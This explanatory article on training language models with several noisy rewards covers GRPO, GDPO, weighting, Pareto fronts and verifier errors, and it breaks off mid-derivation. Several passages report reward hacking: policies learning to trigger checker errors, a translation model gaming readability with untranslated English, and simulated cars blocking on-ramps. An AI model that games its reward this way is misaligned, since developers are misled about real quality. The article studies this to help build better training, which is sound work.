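# Aligning language models to several noisy rewards at once

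## What does it mean to train a language model on several noisy rewards?

A large language model is a program that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token across a huge body of text, and then usually on examples of good answers. Next, they use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

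Developers usually want a language model's response to be correct, safe, short, readable and formatted so that other software can use it. Each of these criteria is an objective, and each objective usually gets its own reward. The rewards can conflict. For example, a model that must be brief has less room to check its work. The rewards are also noisy, because each one is a measurement that can be wrong.

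A model being trained to solve mathematics problems might earn one point if its final answer matches the answer key, one if its response stays within 4,000 tokens, and one if its reasoning and answer are inside the right tags. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used the first two rewards to train three models on competition problems. The format reward follows *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained reasoning models on the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally.

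### The training loop

Each round of training starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, which differ because it picks its tokens partly at random. The reward functions score every response, and a formula turns the scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each response did than a comparison group. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

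A popular way to compute advantages is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well a response ought to do. GRPO drops that network and compares the responses to one prompt with each other. If the policy writes n responses and they earn total rewards r₁ to rₙ, the advantage of response i is:

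Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the mathematics model writes four responses to one problem:

| Response | Correct | Within 4,000 tokens | Format | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, 6,200 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B: right, 3,100 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +1.41 |
| C: wrong, 1,500 tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| D: wrong, 7,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.41 |

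The four totals have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, so training pushes the policy towards B and away from D. The format reward has no effect here, because all four responses earned it and subtracting the mean cancels it. The long right answer gets the same total as the short wrong one, because at equal weights a point for brevity is worth as much as a point for being right. If all four totals were the same, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

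For each token in a response, the algorithm divides the token's probability under the updated policy by its probability when the policy generated the response, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Clipping removes any further gain once the ratio leaves a set band around 1, which keeps a single step from changing the policy too much. When the reward arrives only at the end of a response, all of its tokens share one advantage, so a muddled paragraph in a response with the right answer gets the same credit as the rest.

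Repeated thousands of times, this loop can carry the policy a long way from the model it started as. Developers often add a cost for that distance, the KL penalty, and maximise:

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over responses the policy writes, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two models agree. If the policy's typical response is ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty is about 2.3β. The penalty is useful because the rewards are imperfect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that a policy that drifts too far may start to exploit weaknesses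 in a reward model instead of getting better.

The strength of the KL penalty, set by the coefficient β, varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 with 16 responses, and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, which let the policy move even further from its starting point. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained models on rubric rewards with no KL penalty. Methods also differ in where they apply the penalty. PPO normally subtracts it from the reward at each token, whereas GRPO adds it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, so it doesn't affect the advantages.

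Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, without a separate reward model. It can do this because of a mathematical link between a reward and the best policy for that reward under a KL penalty.

### Where the rewards come from

Preference reward models came into wide use first. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Developers then take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and train it so that the gap between two responses' scores predicts which one people choose. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of 0 means that people would choose each response half the time, a gap of 1 means that they would choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time,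 and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding 10 to every score would leave these predictions unchanged, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

The judgements can come from a language model instead of people. For its helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had another of its language models compare pairs of responses, four times per pair with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. DeepSeek trained its safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

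Collecting separate data for helpfulness and safety goes back at least to an early Anthropic project, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which used two sets of comparisons. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model to assist with ordinary text tasks and picked the better reply. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply, so that training could steer away from it. Reward models trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance (about half right) on the other, which means the two sets often favoured opposite replies. Training on a mixture worked much better, and larger reward models were less sensitive to the proportions.

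Later work suggests that part of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on how one measures helpfulness. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained for helpfulness did best on standard helpfulness tests, while those trained for harmlessness did better on tests full of replies that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. The two objectives still conflicted when a single reward model was trained on both.

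For mathematics and code, developers now mostly use verifiers, which check whether a response is correct and usually return 1 or 0. Gupta and Joshi group them by what they do. Answer checkers pull out the final answer and compare it with a key. Execution-based checkers run a program against tests or check a formal proof with a proof checker. Model-based verifiers are language models that compare a response with a trusted answer. DeepSeek chose rule-based verifiers for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit learned reward models during large-scale training, and because retraining those models takes a lot of computing power.

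Most requests have no reference answer to check a reply against. A rubric instead splits the judgement of a reply into separate criteria. For a question about a headache, the criteria might be that the reply asks how long the headache has lasted and lists the signs that call for a doctor. A judge, normally another language model, marks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the marks (*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, 2026). Some judges give partial credit. For example, the judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, marks each criterion from 0 to 4.

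### Turning several rewards into one

GRPO needs one number per response, so somebody has to decide how the rewards combine. Any rule that turns the list of rewards into a single score is a scalarisation. The common choice is the linear one:

total = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_d r_d

Here d is the number of objectives, and the weights w are usually fixed before training. *DEEPRUBRIC* gives a weight of 0.5 to the rubric, 0.2 each to format and citation quality, and 0.1 to search use. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, write the same sum with weights that add to one and subtract a penalty for distance from the reference model.

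The weights are a poor guide to what the trained model will do, even when they match how much someone cares about each reward. Kim and colleagues point out that someone who cares three times as much about helpfulness as about harmlessness may set the weights to 0.75 and 0.25 and still get a model that behaves differently from what they intended. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of this from mathematics training, in which a model was rewarded for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. With GRPO, accuracy averaged 0.832 across the best checkpoints when its weight was 0.5, and 0.837 when its weight was 0.25.

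Conflict between rewards can hurt a model's performance. In one experiment, *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) added a length penalty to a rubric reward. The penalty began at 8,000 tokens of reasoning and grew until the reward reached zero at 16,000. The model's reasoning became much shorter, but its score on the benchmark CL-bench fell from 24.6 to 20.91, below the 22.8 it had scored before any reinforcement learning.

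The mathematics model has the same problem. When Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with plain GRPO, it earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness reward dipped. On problems from AIME, a difficult American competition, the share of its responses over 4,000 tokens fell from 91.5% before training to 10.8% after, and its accuracy fell from 29.8% to 23.1%. Whether this was a good trade is a judgment about how much the saved tokens are worth relative to the lost accuracy.

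A formula can still rule out bad trades by checking for Pareto dominance. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. In the AIME case, neither the old model nor the new one dominates, because one is more accurate and the other gives shorter responses. The Pareto front is the set of available outcomes that no other available outcome dominates, so improving one objective from any point on it means giving up some of another.

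Researchers often want to compare whole fronts, and for this they use the hypervolume, the size of the region that a set of outcomes dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. Imagine three versions of the mathematics model, and write each as a pair of its accuracy and the share of its responses within the length limit:

- P scores (0.8, 0.3)
- Q scores (0.6, 0.7)
- R scores (0.5, 0.6)

Q scores higher than R on both objectives, so the front consists of only P and Q. With the reference point at (0, 0), Q dominates a rectangle of area 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. P adds only the strip where its accuracy exceeds Q's, which is 0.2 wide and 0.3 high and has an area of 0.06. The hypervolume is therefore 0.48. A fourth version, S, at (0.7, 0.5) would also lie on the front and would raise the hypervolume to 0.50. Lu, Wang and colleagues call this gain of 0.02 the hypervolume contribution of the new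 point. With three objectives, the same calculation uses boxes instead of rectangles.

The choice of reference point can change whether P or Q scores higher. Measured from (0, 0), P alone scores 0.24 and Q alone scores 0.42. Suppose nobody would use a model with an accuracy below 0.55, so we move the reference point to (0.55, 0). P then scores 0.075 and Q scores 0.035. Some studies derive the reference point from their own results. *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) places it 0.05 beyond the worst value from any of the compared methods, so adding one very weak method can change the scores of all the others.

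### How a reward can be wrong

A verifier can make two kinds of mistakes. It can reward a wrong response, which is a false positive, or withhold the reward from a right one, which is a false negative. Youden's index J combines the rates of these mistakes into one number, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, but it leaves out which responses the verifier gets wrong.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction that matters most for training, between random and non-random errors. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the prompt or response. For example, a checker that flips each verdict with 20% probability makes random errors. The policy cannot learn to cause or avoid these errors, so the error rates stay constant throughout training.

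A systematic error depends on some feature of the prompt or the response. For example, if the answer key has "0.5", a checker that compares text character by character marks every response that ends in "1/2" as wrong. The policy can learn to avoid this error by writing decimals, and it can also learn to trigger errors that raise its reward. Egashira and colleagues deliberately built such errors into an exact checker for sums of decimal numbers. One version accepted wrong answers close enough to the true value, and another accepted any response that contained a chosen word. With errors like these, the error rate measured before training may be a poor estimate of the later rate, because the policy's responses change.

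In GRPO, a scoring error on one response also affects the others in its group. If the checker wrongly rejects response B in the table because it wrote "1/2", the four totals become 2, 2, 2 and 1. The advantage of B falls from +1.41 to +0.58. The advantage of C, the short wrong answer, rises from 0 to +0.58, although its own three scores were all accurate. Training now reinforces C because of the checker's error on B, and the length reward puts C above D.

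A reward can also be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. An exact token counter may give the length point to a padded response of 3,900 tokens but not to a tight proof of 4,100. Similarly, a model may reach the right answer through invalid steps. Gupta and Joshi note that accepting such a response is correct if the designer wanted only a correct final answer, but a false positive if the designer wanted sound reasoning. More accurate checking does not fix a criterion that leaves out part of what people want. Liu, Shi and Sun add that verifiable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality and do not directly cover helpfulness, safety or tone.

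All three problems create a gap between the proxy reward, which training maximises, and the quality that the designers want. To track that quality, researchers need a reference score, which comes from an exact checker or a stronger judge that they keep out of training. Egashira and colleagues could compute one at every step because sums of decimals have exact answers. For an essay or medical advice, the reference score is only an estimate.

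Reward hacking occurs when the proxy reward rises while the intended quality stalls or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition and examined when a proxy is safe, meaning that raising it can never lower the true reward. If every possible policy is allowed, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are safe for each other only when one of them is constant, which makes it useless for training. Rewarding only part of what one wants, such as correctness without clarity, is usually unsafe too.

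Their result concerns what could happen across all policies. Definitions differ on whether a particular trained policy has hacked its reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the policy with a baseline. In its traffic simulation, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed blocked the motorway on-ramps, so that cars already on the motorway could move freely while the others stood still. This counts as reward hacking because the true reward was lower than under ordinary human driving. Comparing with a baseline can change the verdict in milder cases. Suppose the mathematics model starts at 50% accuracy, climbs to 62% and slides back to 55% while its verifier reward keeps rising. If the starting model is the baseline, this is not reward hacking, because accuracy is still higher than at the start. On the broader definition, reward hacking began when accuracy stopped rising at 62%, and only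 a reference score would have revealed it.

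## What is lost when rewards are added with fixed weights?

In practice, more of the trouble with fixed weights comes from what averages leave out and from how GRPO handles the sum than from the shape of the Pareto front. The textbook objection, which Lu, Wang and colleagues repeat for language models, is that a weighted sum can find the parts of the front that bulge outwards but misses any part that curves inwards. This objection mostly doesn't apply to language models because they choose their responses partly at random.

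### What linear weights can reach

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, scored for correctness and readability. X scores (1, 0), Y scores (0, 1) and Z scores (0.4, 0.4). No response dominates another, so if a policy has to give the same response every time, all three lie on the Pareto front. But no pair of weights that add to one gives Z the highest total, because Z's total is always 0.4 and the better of X and Y always has at least 0.5.

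A policy that randomly gives X half the time and Y the other half has average rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which beats Z on both objectives. Once such policies are allowed, Z is no longer on the front, so nothing is lost if no choice of weights selects it. More generally, mixing any two policies can produce every point on the straight line between their average rewards. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, so its front cannot curve inwards.

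*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concluded from this that the full Pareto front is needed only when policies must be deterministic and preferences may be nonlinear. Many researchers still believed that the set had an irregular shape for ordinary policies, which choose each action from the current situation alone, rather than picking one of several policies at random at the start. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proved that the set is convex for ordinary policies. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that in tasks of fixed length the set is a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some sum with positive weights. This holds only if the policy may choose actions at random.

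The objection still partly applies to restricted families of models. A model that always writes its most likely token is deterministic, so it cannot mix different responses. A network of limited size may be unable to represent a mixture that is possible in theory. Lu, Wang and colleagues also argue that a model's rewards are not a convex function of its parameters, so training may fail to find a good point even when the reward weights favour it.

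Fixed weights also give poor control over the balance between rewards. Qiu and colleagues consider two responses that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights, every mixture of the two has the same total, so training does not push the policy toward an even split rather than either extreme. If one weight rises slightly, the best policy gives the same response every time. This is typical, according to Lu, Herman and Yu, because almost every choice of weights leads to a corner of the set of achievable rewards. The mixtures in between need exact weights that nobody could find in practice. Lu, Herman and Yu therefore add a strongly concave function of the policy's probabilities to the reward, which makes one particular mixture the best.

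A strong enough KL penalty can also keep a language model giving both responses. Suppose the reference model gives the two responses equally often and the weights are 0.51 and 0.49, so one response's weighted reward is 0.012 higher. The policy that maximises average reward minus the penalty gives the higher-reward response with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.012/β)), where β is the penalty coefficient. With the β of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the probability is 57%. With the 0.001 from *DeepSeek-R1*, it is over 99.99%.

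### What an average hides

A policy that picks X or Y with equal probability beats Z on average, but each user sees only one response, either a correct answer they can't read or a clear answer that is wrong. If Z scored 0.5 on both rewards, the two policies would tie under any weights, although many people would prefer to get Z every time. Similarly, a policy that refuses half of its requests and answers the rest recklessly can have the same average helpfulness and safety as one that gives every user a cautious, partly useful answer.

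Changing the weights cannot break this tie, but a nonlinear rule for scoring each response can. If each response's score were the lower of its two rewards, X and Y would score 0 and the improved Z would score 0.5. The rule has to be applied to each response before averaging. Taking the lower of the two average rewards would leave the policies tied, since both averages are 0.5 for either policy.

### How one reward comes to dominate a sum

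The influence of a reward depends on how much it varies as well as on its weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely each reward tracks the advantage when GRPO uses large groups:

correlation of reward i with the advantage = (σᵢ² + cᵢ) / (σ σᵢ)

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, σ is that of the total, and cᵢ is the sum of reward i's covariances with the other rewards. If the rewards are unrelated, cᵢ is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. Ichihara and colleagues simulated two unrelated rewards with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 5. The total has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. An objective tends to improve only when its reward rises with the advantage, so training does little to increase the reward with the smaller standard deviation.

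Only variation within a group matters. The standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward falls from 0.5 when the policy earns it half the time to 0.14 when the policy earns it 98% of the time. A reward's influence therefore changes as the policy learns, even if its weight stays fixed.

Ichihara and colleagues found this problem in translation from English to Japanese. They rewarded three small models for accuracy, using an automatic score called BLEURT, and for readability, using a formula that penalises difficult Japanese words. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it returned a simpler English sentence instead of a Japanese translation. That sentence contained no difficult Japanese words and scored 0.99 for readability. A judge model not used in training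 preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately, the figure was 68.8%. The other two models did better than their originals even with plain GRPO, but separate normalisation helped them too.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured the same effect in the gradient, which sets the direction and size of the parameter change. They trained models without answer keys, using one reward for agreement with the model's other answers and another for the model's confidence in its tokens. The agreement reward runs from 0 to 1, while the scale of the confidence reward depends on the size of the vocabulary. When they added the two before normalising, the confidence reward contributed about ten times as much to the gradient as the agreement reward, and accuracy suffered.

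A dominant reward also affects the size of every advantage in the group. The variance of the total reward is the sum of the individual rewards' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one reward's variance makes up 91% of this sum, so GRPO divides every advantage by a number that mostly reflects that reward.

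Rewards that conflict cause the opposite problem. Their covariance is negative, so the total varies little and GRPO divides by a small standard deviation. This can turn noise into large advantages (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026, *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*). Suppose one response is right but too long, another is short but wrong, and a minor style reward gives one of them an extra 0.01. The totals are 1.01 and 1, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation produces advantages as large as if one response had earned every reward and the other none.

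### What GRPO throws away

Even rewards on identical scales lose information in GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues show this with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. The table lists the main cases, along with the results of their alternative, GDPO, before its last step:

| Rewards of response 1 | Rewards of response 2 | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
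| (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0, 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1, 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

These figures use the standard deviation that divides by n − 1. The earlier mathematics example divided by n, which would turn each 0.71 here into 1. Either way, GRPO gives a response that wins on both rewards the same advantage as one that wins on a single reward, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap.

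GRPO also discards information about which rewards a response earned. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with the other responses in the group fixed, a response's advantage depends only on the weighted total of its rewards. It is debatable whether this is a flaw. If the weights express exactly what the designer wants, two responses with the same total are equally good, and the policy should treat them alike. The information is worth keeping mainly when the weights are only a rough guess, as they usually are.

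An obvious fix is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. The totals (0, 1) then give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, while (0, 2) gives −1 and 1. Some published variants of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, do this, although they were designed to stop a question's difficulty from distorting its influence. The change doesn't stop one reward from dominating the others, because each reward keeps the same share of the total. In the translation experiment, the judge preferred the Llama model trained with Dr. GRPO to the original 42.6% of the time, which was more often than with GRPO but still less than half the time.

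### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, changes the order of the steps. For each prompt, it normalises every reward across the group on its own. If rₖ,ᵢ is reward k for response i, then

Aₖ,ᵢ = (rₖ,ᵢ − mean(rₖ)) / std(rₖ)

It then adds the normalised rewards using the chosen weights:

Sᵢ = w₁A₁,ᵢ + w₂A₂,ᵢ + … + w_d A_d,ᵢ

Finally, it normalises these sums over all the responses to all the prompts in the batch:

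final advantage = (Sᵢ − mean(S over the batch)) / (std(S over the batch) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Each group's sums already average zero, so the final batch step only rescales them. Because this step divides every group by the same number, a response that wins on both rewards keeps twice the advantage of one that wins on a single reward. The step also stops advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without it. Ichihara and colleagues had already proposed normalising each reward separately in *MO-GRPO*, without weights or the batch step. They proved that, if the rewards are unrelated, each of K rewards has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, whatever its scale.

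GDPO is still a weighted sum. Within one group, the weight on reward k is simply wₖ divided by that reward's standard deviation, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists it among the methods of scalarisation. It can therefore lose some of the same distinctions as GRPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues give a case with three responses in which one reward is (1, 1, 0) and the other is (0, 0, 1). All the totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero, and they write that GDPO's would not be. At equal weights, that is incorrect:

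- The first reward has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.58, which gives (0.58, 0.58, −1.15).
- The second has a mean of 1/3 and the same standard deviation, which gives (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15).

In GDPO, the normalized values of two equally weighted rewards cancel exactly when their total is constant across the group, since one reward must fall by as much as the other rises. This leaves the responses tied. Unequal weights break the tie, but they do so in GRPO too. With three or more rewards, GDPO can separate some responses that have equal totals.

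Separate normalisation can also magnify errors. Suppose 16 responses all have the right format, but a faulty checker rejects one of them. If the standard deviation is computed by dividing by n, GDPO gives that response a format advantage of −3.9. In GRPO, the mistake would lower the response's advantage by about 1.7 if half of the answers were correct and correctness was unrelated to the error. But normalising each reward separately helps when the reward that varies most is also the noisiest. Ichihara and colleagues tested a choice among 50 options with three rewards, which all reflected the same underlying value but had noise with standard deviations of about 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while separate normalisation improved all three.

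### How well GDPO works

Liu, Dong and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, in which a model picks a software function and fills in its parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters for 100 steps on about 4,000 examples, with four responses per prompt, and ran each method five times. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. On the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use, the smaller model's average accuracy rose from 17.9% before training to 30.2% with GRPO and 32.8% with GDPO. The share of its responses in the correct format rose from 4.7% to 76.3% with GRPO and 80.7% with GDPO. For the larger model, GDPO scored 1.7 percentage points higher than GRPO on accuracy and 0.6 points higher on format.

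They also trained the smaller model with GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation. Its accuracy averaged 29.3%, close to ordinary GRPO, but none of its responses had the correct format. This is probably because the two rewards differ in scale. When the responses in a group tie on correctness, ordinary GRPO scales up their differences in format. Without the division, those groups produce small updates compared with groups in which correctness varies by several points.

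The mathematics models trained for 500 steps on 40,000 problems, with 16 responses per problem and equal weights on correctness and length. The table gives the accuracy on AIME, followed by the share of responses over the limit:

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 91.5% | 23.1%, 10.8% | 29.4%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 85.6% | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% |
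| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 71.3% | 54.6%, 2.5% | 56.9%, 0.1% |

For the smallest model, GDPO cut the share of over-long responses from 91.5% to 6.5% with almost no loss of accuracy. With GRPO, the same model's correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps and its longest responses grew again, while GDPO kept improving on both. The two larger models lost accuracy on AIME with either method. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer over-long responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons, but it was more accurate in only 10, with one tie.

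The AIME test has 30 problems, so the gap of 6.3 points on the smallest model is about two problems, although the researchers averaged over 16 attempts at each one. They report only one result per setting for mathematics, so it is hard to tell how much the results would change if they trained again. GDPO differs from GRPO by normalising rewards separately and by adding a batch step, and they did not test GRPO with only the batch step added.

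Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems. With rewards for passing tests and for short correct programs, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks, by 1.1 to 3.3 points, with responses of similar length. When they added a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer over-long responses. On the Codeforces benchmark, adding this reward reduced GDPO's share of buggy programs from 5.6% to 1.8%, but also lowered its pass rate from 71.2% to 69.4%.

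Results from other groups are mixed. Chen and colleagues report that models trained with GDPO were on average about 2% more accurate than those trained with GRPO at answering questions about images. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of four sizes on programming problems with seven rewards. Averaged over four coding benchmarks, GDPO and GRPO scored within 0.2 points of each other for the three models with up to 3 billion parameters. At 7 billion, GDPO solved 48.9% of problems and GRPO 47.3%. Their method, CorrGRPO, did better than both at every size and reached 51.5% on the largest model. It keeps each reward's share of the total the same as in GRPO and changes only the number that GRPO divides by, using the correlations between rewards instead of their covariances. This suggests that the size of each update matters as well as the balance between rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma,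 2026), a practitioner's self-published account of training on a small budget, describes four GDPO runs that failed.

### Why lowering the length weight changed little

GDPO does not determine which objective matters more. In the earlier example with four responses to one problem, it still gives the long right answer the same advantage as the short wrong one. Someone who cares more about correctness would reduce the weight on length.

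Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with the correctness weight fixed at 1 and the length weight set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. With GRPO, the share of AIME responses over the length limit was 2.1%, 2.5%, 2.3% and 4.9%, respectively. With GDPO, it was 0.2%, 1.5%, 0.8% and 3.9%. The share was 85.6% before training, so even a length weight of 0.25 was enough to bring nearly all responses under the limit.

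They attribute this to difficulty, since a model can learn to write less much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. Which reward is easier depends on the task. *SAW* (2026), which changes the weights during training, reports a tool-calling experiment in which the correctness reward levelled off quickly while the format reward was still changing.

In their results, GRPO with equal weights reduced the 7B model's AIME accuracy by 5.2 points and raised the share of responses within the length limit by 83.5 points. A change like this raises the weighted sum at equal weights, and would do so at any length weight above 5.2/83.5, or about 0.06. This figure is only a guide because training used other problems, but the lowest length weight they tried was four times as high.

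### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

A conditioned reward makes the priority explicit by paying for one objective only if the response does well enough on another. Liu, Dong and colleagues gave the length point only to responses that were both correct and within 4,000 tokens. For the four responses in the mathematics example, the advantages become:

| Response | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
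|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right, too long | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.42 |
| B: right, short | +1.41 | +2.00 | +1.51 | +2.73 |
| C: wrong, short | 0 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.58 |
| D: wrong, too long | −1.41 | −2.00 | −0.90 | −1.58 |

The GDPO columns again leave out the batch step. With conditioning, the long right answer now ranks above the short wrong one under both methods.

The trained models changed accordingly. These are the AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, again with accuracy first and the share of over-long responses second:

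| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2%, 2.1% | 53.1%, 0.2% | 53.3%, 29.2% | 57.7%, 12.3% |
| 0.25 | 53.3%, 4.9% | 54.7%, 3.9% | 56.8%, 51.2% | 57.7%, 32.8% |

Training with GDPO and a conditioned length reward raised the model's accuracy above its initial 55.4% and greatly reduced the number of responses that were too long. The length reward's weight now also worked as a control, since each reduction in it let more AIME responses exceed the limit under both methods.

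At the lower length weight, conditioning improved accuracy more than switching algorithms did. It raised average accuracy on the five mathematics benchmarks by 1.8 points for GRPO and 1.9 for GDPO, while switching from GRPO to GDPO added about half a point. At a length weight of 1, conditioning did not improve GRPO's average accuracy but raised GDPO's by 1.6 points.

Even when the length reward is conditioned on correctness, the policy can gain by giving up some accuracy for shorter answers, so Liu, Dong and colleagues slightly overstate the effect when they write that conditioning forces the model to maximise the more important reward first. At a length weight of 1, a short right answer earns 2 points, a long right answer earns 1, and a wrong answer earns none. The policy therefore gains from writing less as long as its chance of being right stays above half of what it was. At a weight of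 0.25, that chance has to stay above 80% of what it was. If the policy can solve a problem only at length, it still earns a point for doing so, which may be why so many AIME responses still exceeded the limit.

A reward for quality can also depend on length. For image captions, Ye and colleagues give the reward for good language only when a caption's length, relative to a reference caption, falls within a set range. They chose this over a steady length penalty because a penalty could push the model towards the reference length before it had explored other options. For search agents, Verma also recommends making secondary rewards depend on correctness. Alternatively, developers can treat brevity as a constraint that the policy has to meet instead of a reward.

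Conditioning makes the policy more dependent on the verifier. Under the ordinary sum, response B keeps a GRPO advantage of +0.58 when the verifier wrongly rejects it. With a conditioned reward, the same mistake also removes B's length point, and its advantage falls from +1.51 to −0.58, the same advantage the two wrong answers get.

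## Why do some objectives get worse while the total reward rises?

Training optimizes only the combined score, so one objective can fall as long as the others gain more. This happened to correctness in the mathematics training by Liu, Dong and colleagues. Lu and Jiang call the pattern cross-objective interference in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They used fixed rules for nearly all of their rewards to keep the scoring errors of judge models out of the results, so interference can occur without noisy rewards.

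### The covariance law

Their main theoretical result gives the effect of one small training step on each objective:

change in average reward m ≈ η × Cov(rₘ, s)

Here rₘ is the reward for objective m, s is the combined score and η is the step size. The covariance is over the current policy's responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts. It is positive when responses with a higher s tend to have a higher rₘ.

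The law follows from how a step moves probability between responses. Suppose the new policy maximises the average combined score minus 1/η times its KL divergence from the old policy. The solution reweights every response exponentially:

new probability = old probability × exp(η s) / average of exp(η s)

When η is small, exp(η s) is close to 1 + η s, so each response's probability is multiplied by about 1 + η(s − s̄), where s̄ is the average score. The average of rₘ then changes by about η times the average of rₘ(s − s̄), which is the covariance of rₘ and s. The error is of order η².

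Putting s itself in place of rₘ shows why the total keeps rising. The covariance of the score with itself is its variance, which is never negative. No such guarantee covers the individual objectives. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into one term per reward:

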